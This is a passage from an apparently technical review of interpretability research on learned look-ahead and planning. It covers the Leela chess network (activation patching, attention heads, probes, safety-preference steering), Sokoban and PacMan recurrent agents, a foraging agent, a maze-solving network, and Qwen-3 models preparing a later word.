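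Squares exchange information through attention heads, of which each layer has 24. For a receiving square *i* and a sending square *j*, a head computes a weight that is roughly

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j + b_{ij})$$

where $q_i$ comes from the receiving square's list, $k_j$ from the sending square's list, and $b_{ij}$ from the whole board. The softmax turns the scores of all 64 senders into positive weights that add up to 1, and the receiving square gets a mixture of their information in those proportions. One head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for each position, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

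To score a move, the network takes the dot product of a vector from the square where the piece starts and a vector from the square where it lands. No other square contributes directly. Information about a later move can therefore affect the current move's score only if it reaches one of these two squares before the last layer.

The original network also takes in the seven previous positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further to work without them, because their experiments needed altered boards and inventing a plausible history for each would have been hard. The adjusted network was as strong as the original.

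### Learning from a planner's results

During training, the program plays games against itself and picks each move by MCTS, which visits promising moves more often than others. For a position *s*, the policy network's target for each move *a* is that move's share of the visits:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

If the search made 90 of its 100 visits to a knight move, the target probability for that move is 0.9. Training then reduces the cross-entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$ between the targets $\pi$ and the network's probabilities $p$.

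In the full AlphaZero procedure, the improved network guides the next round of searches. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model that keeps producing stronger, search-assisted players whose play is then distilled back into it. The version that Jenner and colleagues used did not go through this cycle. It was trained by supervised learning on searches that an earlier network had guided. The policy's own target came only from these searches, but the results of the games also directly shaped the layers that the policy shares with a second output, which learns to predict whether the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss.

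Leela therefore meets neither condition in the definition of model-free reinforcement learning. It did not learn its policy from reward alone, and its training data came from a procedure that used the rules of chess as a perfect transition model.

This weakens the argument considerably. The Sokoban studies test whether planning can arise when nothing in training plans, and Leela cannot provide evidence on that question. Learning look-ahead obviously helps a network predict what a search will recommend, since the search itself looks ahead. Someone who believes that planning always needs a model somewhere could accept every finding about Leela and reply that the model was in the training procedure.

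But the policy's target contains only one number for each legal move in the current position. It leaves out the lines that the search examined, the opponent's replies and the squares that matter two moves later. If the network represents a later move, it learned that representation on its own, as a way to predict the current move or the result of the game. It probably didn't copy the representation from the network that guided the search, either. In early experiments with newer Leela models, Monroe and colleagues found that transformers became about equally strong whether their training games came from convolutional networks or from other transformers, and convolutional networks have no attention heads that a transformer could copy.

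Leela also bears on the question, left open by MuZero, of whether a network trained on search results learns to search within one pass or only learns which moves a search tends to select. Researchers have examined the internals of Leela's network. To someone inspecting it, the training history may matter less than the finished program, which contains neither a search procedure nor a separate world model. Anyone who classified agents by their parts would call it a reactive policy.

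### A puzzle and its altered twin

Strong players don't need to calculate in every position, and Jenner and colleagues expected the same of Leela. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and looked for positions where simple pattern recognition would probably fail. Each puzzle has one winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves, counting each side's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's second.

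They filtered the puzzles with the help of a much weaker network, which has only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious.

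About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

Activation patching requires a second input for each puzzle, so the researchers made a slightly altered version of each one. A program generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. The researchers kept those in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's assessment of that move hardly changed. They then discarded variants that made the position much better for the player and chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. The chosen variant therefore differs from the puzzle in a detail that strongly affects Leela's output but that a shallow player would overlook.

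In one example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The first move loses a knight and is good only because of the rook move that follows. The altered version of the position differs at h6, which is on the same file as h4, and the knight move no longer works there.

The researchers ran Leela on the puzzle and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the twin. In an early layer, the replacement did the most damage at h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, it did the most damage at h4, where the two boards are identical and where the rook lands on the third move. In late layers, it did the most damage at g6, which the network uses to compute the score of the knight move. The information that decides the knight move seems to pass through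 h4, the square where the rook will later land.

### From the third move back to the first

The same sequence appeared on average over the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect by the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They compared this with the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. The comparison is strict because it sets one square, chosen in advance, against whichever of up to 61 others had the largest effect.

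They then patched the output of one attention head at a time. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a far larger effect than patching any other head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the example, this would be the weight from h4 to g6. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

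One number out of 1.5 million can have a large effect. But the effect stays below that threshold in most of the puzzles, so L12H12 cannot be the only route that carries information from a later move to the current one. The researchers say that other heads may do the same job.

Other heads seem to help the network work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that mostly link squares one move apart for a particular type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network considers a future rook move to h4, it might use the rook heads to find what the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information out of the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the type of piece making that move. They left open the link to the square where the piece now stands, so that the network could still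 represent the move itself. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

The test used only puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move, so that the third move had consequences for the network to work out. Of the chess results, this one comes closest to evidence of evaluation, the second condition in Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. But it may have another explanation in some cases. Some puzzles must have first and third landing squares that are a rook's or a bishop's move apart, and in those the block would also cut a direct path back to the first move. That would have stopped the network from using the third move at all, whether or not it had worked out the consequences.

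Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move. They modelled it on L12H12. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, the probe gives each square *y* a probability of being the landing square of the third:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1}\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of 768 numbers at square *y*, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices with 32 rows each. A second probe of the same form finds the square where the piece starts. After layer 12, the first probe identified the correct landing square in 92% of the puzzles held back for testing. The same kind of probe, trained on a network with random weights, did so in 15%.

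The two matrices have about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the one-square Sokoban probes, so the probe could be computing part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The random-network result shows that the probe can't compute most of the answer, at least not from a scrambled version of the board. A stricter test would be to train a small network to predict the third move directly from the position, but the researchers don't report one. Still, their filter makes it unlikely that the third move is easy to guess. The weak network assigned that move a probability of at most 10% even when given the position in which the player has to make it, two moves after the position the probe works from.

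### Longer lines and different kinds of position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network and tools on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. Each digit in a label stands for a landing square, so "112" means the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the knight goes to g6, the pawn takes it there, and the rook goes to h4.

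| Label | What happens | Effect of patching the third landing square | Heads that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | Three moves to three different squares | Medium | None |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that just replied | Smallest | None |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Cannot be told apart from the first move | L11H10, L11H13 |

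The famous head matters most in 112 puzzles, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In longer lines without a checkmate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, seems to perform part of its function.

In five-move puzzles, the importance of the fifth landing square also depends on the label. Patching it has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. The last three digits explain this order, because 223 has the same pattern as 112, 234 as 123, and 233 as 122. Cruz concludes that the network handles the third, fourth and fifth moves much as it handles the first, second and third. This suggests a reusable mechanism that links one move to another, since there is no reason to expect separate rules for each distance to produce the same order. The rule has exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where L12H12 should mainly carry information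 from the fifth move but instead carries it from the third.

Cruz traces look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 2,200 puzzles were long enough, even with a more lenient filter, and patching the seventh landing square had a small effect. The probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The case for the fifth move is much stronger, and Cruz places the seventh near the network's limit. We should expect some limit because Leela has 15 layers for every position and, unlike the DRC, cannot take thinking steps.

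The results for the opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Patching the landing squares of the second and fourth moves had no important direct effect when those squares differed from those of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move and suggested that the reply may be too obvious to matter. Cruz's probes can nevertheless decode both replies, though the fourth move less accurately than the fifth. If the network worked through a line one move at a time, one might expect the fourth move to be at least as easy to decode. Perhaps the network mostly represents the player's own future moves and takes the replies into account less directly.

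### Does the network compare lines?

The evidence so far is compatible with look-ahead along a single line, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for search. Cruz looked for it in puzzles where Leela gives two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30% each. After either move, Leela had to assign at least 70% probability to the next two moves. One line had to be the principal variation, and neither player could be about to deliver mate in it. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these and a few other conditions.

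Patching the landing square of move B made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching A's landing square made it more likely to choose B. This is expected, since the network reads a move's score from its landing square. Patching the square where B's line continues two moves later often had the same effect, so Leela's preference for B depends partly on what B leads to. The same holds for A. L12H12 appears to carry information back along each line with little crossover between them.

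Because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, A's probability can rise just because B's falls, so the rise does not show that the network compared the lines internally. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If a patch cuts B's weight from 45 to 15, the total falls from 100 to 70, and A's probability rises to 45/70, or 64%, even though A's own weight is unchanged. The experiment requires only the final comparison, in which the output stage ranks every legal move by its score.

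"Look-ahead along more than one line" describes this finding better than "search" does, though the network does search in a minimal sense. It follows at least two lines in parallel, scores each first move partly by what comes later, and favours the move with the higher score. MCTS also uses what it has found so far to decide which line to extend, and it checks several replies by the opponent, since a move that wins against one reply may lose to another. Cruz's puzzles could not reveal either ability, because he selected them so that each first move had one expected reply. The sample is also small, as the published patching results cover four types of puzzle, with between 36 and 111 examples of each.

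### Hard puzzles, sacrifices and ordinary positions

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which they expected look-ahead, so one might ask whether this selection produced their result. They reply that they never claimed that Leela looks ahead in every position, and that they set the filters by inspecting a few puzzles, without tuning them to the experiments. The filters also select difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and neither criterion favours any particular square or head. Sandmann and colleagues later found a similar pattern, with somewhat smaller causal effects, in 8,648 other puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the network's final output is a different move. The effects therefore don't depend on choosing puzzles that the network gets right.

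The prevalence of sacrifices is a more serious problem. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original Lichess set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the player has offered. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, nearly all the effects were much stronger in the puzzles with a shared square. Most effects were similar in kind in the other 17%, about 3,800 puzzles. The exception was L12H12, where cutting the single link from the third move to the first did less than cutting all the head's other links.

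A shared square also makes the results ambiguous, because information that seems to travel to the first move's square might be travelling to the second's. In positions where the squares differ, the researchers found that cutting the link from the third move's square to the second's had even less effect than cutting the link to the first's, so the first move's square does seem to matter more. But the main figures are averages that mostly describe sacrifices, so they probably overstate how much Leela depends on the third move in other tactical positions.

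Neither study explains how the network finds the later move. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues identified the kernels that extend a route and the negative values that remove it. Nobody has given a comparable account of how Leela comes to represent the rook move to h4 rather than another move, or how it determines that Black has no better reply. Jenner and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their work.

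Without such an account, it is hard to rule out that the network relies on a large store of tactical patterns. A network that had learned the pattern "offer the knight, the pawn takes, the rook mates" might mark h4 and send that information to g6 without working out anything about the resulting position. Cruz concedes that he cannot tell whether the network is doing "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". The puzzles come from games between people, while Leela learned from games between programs, so it had probably not seen these exact positions, but it could have seen the patterns many times. Pattern matching of this kind would still count as look-ahead. Planning also requires predicting consequences, and the evidence for that comes mainly from the experiment on the heads that follow the moves of the pieces.

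These methods are harder to apply to ordinary positions. In a quiet middlegame, several moves may be about equally good and the opponent may have several sensible replies, so there is no single correct third move to patch or to train a probe on. For a similar reason, Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails, since it might be looking ahead along a different line and they would not know which. One could let Leela choose the moves for both sides from an ordinary position and test whether the landing square of its own third move matters more than other squares. Neither study did this, so the evidence does not show whether Leela looks ahead when it makes a typical move in an ordinary game.

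## When the chess network finds the right move and plays another

In thousands of the puzzles that Leela fails, the winning move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer, but the network outputs a different move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) first asked whether a network refines its answer smoothly from layer to layer. They have since revised the paper to focus on these puzzles, and now argue that look-ahead finds the winning line but a learned preference for safe play then overrides it.

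### A move from every layer

Leela's output stage normally takes the activations only after the last layer. The *logit lens* applies it to the activations after an earlier layer, which gives the move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. The technique comes from work on language models, where it is usually simple to apply. Each step in those networks adds its result to a running total. The network normalises (rescales) only the copy that the next step uses, so the total stays comparable from layer to layer.

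Leela normalises the total itself. Each of its layers has an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes every square separately:

$$h' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha h' + \mathrm{FF}(h'))$$

Here *h* is a square's list of numbers, LN is the normalisation and α is a constant of about 2.34. Activations from an early layer have not gone through the later rescalings, so they cannot be fed directly into the output stage. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set Attn and FF to zero in every later layer but keep the normalisations and their learned scales, without the learned constants that each normalisation adds. Keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. This lens has no trained parts, so unlike a probe, it cannot learn to compute the answer itself.

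The table follows one puzzle, in which Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate on the next move. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, which loses. The ratings come from a tournament between policies read from different layers. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the last.

| Read after | Tournament rating | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
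| Input | 351 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 997 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until layer 10 and then rises steeply. The last layer adds almost 600 points, more than any other layer, although it makes the network's answer to this puzzle worse. In the middle layers, the ranking of moves is almost uncorrelated with the final ranking.

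A winning move may be the top choice at some layer for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and three of them lose badly. The winning move probably leads at that depth because it is a capture, since a single layer can compute little about what follows.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the winning first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched the Lichess collection with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it can follow the winning line after someone else has started it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones under the same filters.

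The filters select for hard puzzles, so forgetting is less common among puzzles in general. On 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, Leela solves 88.6%, and the paper's other figures imply that about 450 of the failures are forgotten puzzles. Of these forgotten puzzles, 57% involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the filtered set, Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases, and almost half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

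The network shows signs of look-ahead in both forgotten and solved puzzles. A probe can read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. In forgotten puzzles, patching the third move's landing square also lowers the odds of the correct first move. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that the researchers could test this way, the effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square.

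Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles. That may be slightly overstated, given the gap of 11 percentage points between the probes. Part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes trained on a random network also do worse on forgotten puzzles. But a weaker representation of the winning line could still explain some of the failures without any override.

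It is also unclear how often look-ahead initially gave the winning move its lead. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still led after layer 13, and cut the link in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other link in that head. Cutting the matching link in a second head, which Cruz had identified, raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the control. These rates are lower bounds on how often the lead depended on look-ahead, since the information could take other routes. But the winning move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles, and a general tendency to favor checks and captures may have been enough to give it that lead.

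### The value of the position

For each forgotten puzzle, the researchers played the correct move and the move Leela chose on the board, and ran the network again on each new position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's second output, the value head, gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move. Because these values came from additional runs, they may not reflect what the network had computed when it chose its move.

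At the puzzle position itself, the value head does not recognise the win. It gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. The Bellman equation, averaged over the moves *m* that the policy π might play, explains why a low value makes sense here:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the winning move an average probability of 16.9%, and the value head estimates about a 75.7% chance of winning after it. The winning move therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points to the expected chance of winning under the policy. The other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. Both outputs indicate that Leela is unlikely to win, because it is unlikely to play the winning move. Comparing them on the original position would not reveal that a win was available.

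### A preference for safe play

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of another chess program. People wrote its terms by hand, and each term scores a position on one property, such as the safety of the player's king or the threats against the opponent. For each layer ℓ and term *c*, the researchers computed the average change in the score that the layer's preferred moves would cause:

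$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move *m*. They did this for 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They tested whether this shift causes the failures by steering the network against it. For each term, they computed the direction in the activations that most increases the output's preference for the property it measures, averaged over many ordinary positions. Then they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at every square. The best setting reduced the weight of the opponent's threats in Leela's output by subtracting a vector half as long as a typical activation after layer 13, just before the last layer. This recovered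 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. On the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, well above the average result for random vectors.

With steering, Leela solved 519 more of those puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before, about 1.5% of its earlier successes. Sandmann and colleagues don't say what kind of puzzles those 129 were. If their explanation is right, most should call for a defensive or quiet move, so sorting them by type would be a useful test.

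The 519 gains are also less specific to forgotten puzzles than you would expect from the 71.7%. By the paper's percentages, only about 280 were forgotten puzzles, and no layer had solved the other 240 or so. Steering therefore does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. It makes Leela more aggressive, which tends to be right in puzzles because the solution is often a sacrifice or a forcing move.

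The safety terms might simply mark checks and captures. The researchers found that terms more closely tied to such moves tend to steer better, but the correlation is moderate. Three of the four safety terms improved the results more than their link to these moves would predict.

Steering much earlier, after layer 2, gives better evidence for an override. The probability of the winning move then stays close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement appears only in the last layer. If steering had helped the network find better solutions, the improvement should have appeared sooner. The last feed-forward step seems especially important, because the winning move still ranks first just before it in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. However, every forgotten puzzle has a wrong final answer by definition, so some of the reversals were bound to occur at the last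 step.

Sandmann and colleagues do not trace how the weights produce this preference. The Stockfish terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they score only the position right after a move. Safety is a plausible name for what the steering vectors change, but it may not match a single feature in the network. Sandmann and colleagues ran the causal experiments on only one network. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but did not test whether look-ahead or a preference for safety plays the same role there.

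### What search would have recommended

Leela learned its policy by copying the results of search, so the search might have favored the safe moves. To check this, the researchers ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the training target would have favored the winning move.

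This means Leela is not faithfully copying a cautious search, but its preference for safety may still come from training. The network learned to reduce its average error over positions from its own games, which probably did not include these puzzles. Caution could reduce the average error and still fail in rare positions where a sacrifice wins. The last layer shows this trade-off, since its policy is further from the search's recommendation than layer 13's in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but closer in about 93% of solved ones.

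### From a decoded line to the move played

The Sokoban probes learned from what the agent later did, so a decoded plan that the agent did not follow counted as an error. The chess probes learn the third move of the puzzle's solution, even if Leela plays something else. For forgotten puzzles, the researchers must also give the probe the landing square of the correct first move, because Leela chooses a different one. The 79% accuracy therefore shows that Leela often represents how the winning line would continue after the correct first move. Anyone who used that line to predict Leela's play would get the first move wrong in every forgotten puzzle.

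Testing for a causal effect does not remove the problem. In the puzzle with the queen on f1, cutting the single link from the third move to the first lowers the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The represented line affects the output, but not enough to determine the move. To predict the network's behaviour, an inspector also needs to know what competes with the decoded line and how often the network follows that line.

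Trusting an earlier layer would not help overall. Reading Leela's move after layer 13 instead of at the output would get 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles right but about 5,500 of the solved ones wrong. A short search works much better. When Leela's engine evaluates only eight positions before moving, it plays the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles and still gets almost all the solved ones right. With 2,048 positions, it finds the correct first move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles. But search requires a world model, in this case the rules of chess, which the network lacks and the inspector would have to supply.

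## Evidence from other games, other networks and language models

A DRC playing Sokoban is close to the best case for finding a hidden planner, because the network's memory is shaped like the board, the game's rules are local and mistakes can be irreversible. Researchers have also studied networks and tasks that lack one or more of these features. They found less planning, or tested for it less thoroughly, the further they moved from the original case.

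### Other networks in Sokoban

In the appendices to their paper, Bush and colleagues applied their methods to three more Sokoban agents. Two are DRCs that, like the original, perform nine rounds of convolution before each action, but arrange them differently. The DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, so it has no extra ticks, while the DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times. The third agent is a memoryless ResNet with 24 blocks, each of which applies two convolutions and adds the result to its input.

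| Network | Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | Where probes work best | Effect of editing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(9,1) | 5.3% | Layers 6 to 8 for boxes, 8 and 9 for the agent | Works, with enlarged vectors |
| DRC(1,9) | 0.8% | Its only layer | Works very well for agent routes, less well for box routes |
| ResNet | Not applicable, since it has no memory | About layer 10 for boxes, 16 for the agent | Works best in the first block, with enlarged vectors |

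The DRC(9,1) is the strongest of the three cases, because behaviour, probes and edits all support the conclusion that it plans. It needs more steps in the game to form a plan than the other DRCs do, but it does form one, so planning does not depend on extra ticks. Bush and colleagues describe it as a generic recurrent agent. Its timing is generic, since most recurrent networks also make one pass per step, but its memory is still laid out like the board.

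The DRC(1,9) is a weaker case. Its decoded plans became more accurate over 45 extra ticks, but it solved only 0.8% more medium levels, which would be eight levels in the usual test set of 1,000. Apparently, a plan can match the agent's later moves much more closely without being much more likely to solve the level.

The ResNet has to do all its planning within one forward pass. Bush and colleagues decoded its plans at the first step of four levels and followed them through the first ten layers. In one level, the plan initially sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them, much as in the DRC. In two of the four levels, the network has a working plan by the tenth layer. Probes for the box routes perform best several layers earlier than probes for the agent's own route, which suggests that this network also plans the pushes before the walking.

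The edits are harder to interpret. They worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan there and refines it later. But after one block, each square's activations can depend only on nearby squares, so the network cannot yet have worked out a long route. A large vector added that early might change how later blocks represent the square's contents. For example, the vector for "never" might have the same effect as a wall, so the network would avoid the square whether or not it plans. Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence preliminary.

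### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a pill makes the ghosts flee for 20 turns, and the agent can then eat them for extra reward.

The probe for the direction from which the agent will next enter each square worked in Sokoban but found little here. This isn't surprising, because every open square starts with food on it. An agent that plays well will visit nearly all of them, so a label that covers the rest of the episode reveals little about its current plans. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. To predict the direction too, the probes needed a three-by-three patch of activations, so the network may spread that information over neighbouring squares or may not represent it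 at all.

The decoded squares tend to form connected paths from the agent to a pill or a ghost it can eat. The paths have no fixed length, and the network often revises large parts of them. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues call this "dynamic-horizon forward-facing" planning, unlike the planning of the Sokoban agent, which also builds routes backwards from targets.

The evidence covers only the first of the three conditions for planning, that the agent forms plans. The researchers chose the 16-step label after another had failed, and they regard it as only a correlate of whatever the network represents. For this game they used only probes and made no edits to test whether the decoded paths steer the agent. An agent's next few squares are also fairly easy to guess when it is in a corridor with a ghost behind it.

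### Foraging with a limited view

Sokoban and Mini PacMan both show the agent the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that see only a small part of their world. In their environment, ForageWorld, an agent roams a 96-by-96 grid and sees a window of 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. The cows in one place run out, so the agent must move on and come back later. The reward at each step is

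$$R = 0.1 \times \Big(1 + \sum_x \mathrm{sign}(x - 5)\Big)$$

where *x* runs over health, food, drink and energy, and 5 is half of the maximum. A step with all four above half earns 0.5, and each one that falls below half costs 0.2.

The main agent has a recurrent memory of 512 numbers with no spatial layout. In a new arena, it first walks in widening loops around its starting point, and later returns to known feeding places by fairly direct routes. The researchers looked back 50 steps from each meal and fitted a statistical model of which place the agent had picked. The agent favoured places where it had seen more cows, had eaten less and had been more recently, and avoided places where it had met predators. Agents without memory did much worse and got stuck in small loops.

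Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained linear decoders on the agent's memory. The decoders predicted the agent's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, which the researchers take as evidence of long-range planning. This evidence is weak, because an agent that only tracks its present position could produce the same result. These agents often return towards the starting point, so the present position alone is enough to guess better than chance where the agent will be 50 steps later. A fairer baseline than chance would predict the future position from the agent's present position and recent movement.

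Another of their experiments makes this explanation more likely. During training, the agents had to output their own position relative to the start as well as earn reward. When the researchers removed this extra objective, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance, even though the objective concerned only the present position. Performance also dropped in large arenas, but the agents moved in much the same way. Reward alone can therefore produce the behaviour, but apparently not the decoding result. An agent trained with the extra objective is not strictly model-free in the sense of learning from reward alone, since part of it learns to predict a fact about the environment.

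The researchers' term "planning-like" is therefore fair, but the evidence does not meet the three-condition definition. The researchers decoded a position, but nobody has decoded a route to it. The agent clearly weighs food against danger when it chooses where to go, but it could do so with a learned score for each remembered place, without predicting what will happen on the way. Retraining agents without memory shows that they need memory, but not that a represented future position guides the next move, as the third condition requires.

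### A maze network with a goal that researchers can edit

In ForageWorld, the agent's destination is hard to find in its activations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found a destination represented in a network's activations, but no route. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. Other researchers had trained it with model-free reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

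Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could also draw the agent to a chosen square by raising one of 32,768 activations. They scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right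 corner.

This is close to the test still missing for the Sokoban network's target channels. Researchers can edit the maze network's representation of the goal, and the agent often heads for the location they mark. However, Mini and colleagues did not test for search, and they report none. The network must somehow use the marked location to choose the correct turn at a fork. It could trace the corridors, or it could combine the general direction of the cheese with rules about nearby walls.

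The network's choices are weak evidence that it does not compare routes. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the two goals, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and three distances together predicted which goal it would choose with 82.4% accuracy. One of them is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should not matter to an agent that compares routes by their number of steps. But leaving out this distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and Mini and colleagues are cautious about its role. So far, researchers have decoded the network's goal but have not found a plan.

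### Language models that prepare for a later word

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, even if developers later train them further with reward, so they cannot provide evidence that planning arises from reward alone. Researchers can still use them to test whether a network with no search procedure prepares for later output when it has no board on which to lay out a plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two requirements for latent planning. The model must internally represent a later word in a way that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that the later word fits. These resemble the first and third conditions that Bush and colleagues set. Neither of Hanna and Ameisen's requirements involves evaluating a plan by its consequences, so a model that meets both is looking ahead but not necessarily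 planning.

Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", and the model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it already represents the noun internally. To find this representation, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce the output of one part of a model from a small number of active features, each ideally tied to one concept.

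All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest of the five wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest never wrote it in those cases. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and helped to produce "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the models chose "an" less often. When they instead multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the models chose "an" much more often. Multiplying random features did not help. Multiplying the relevant features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form.

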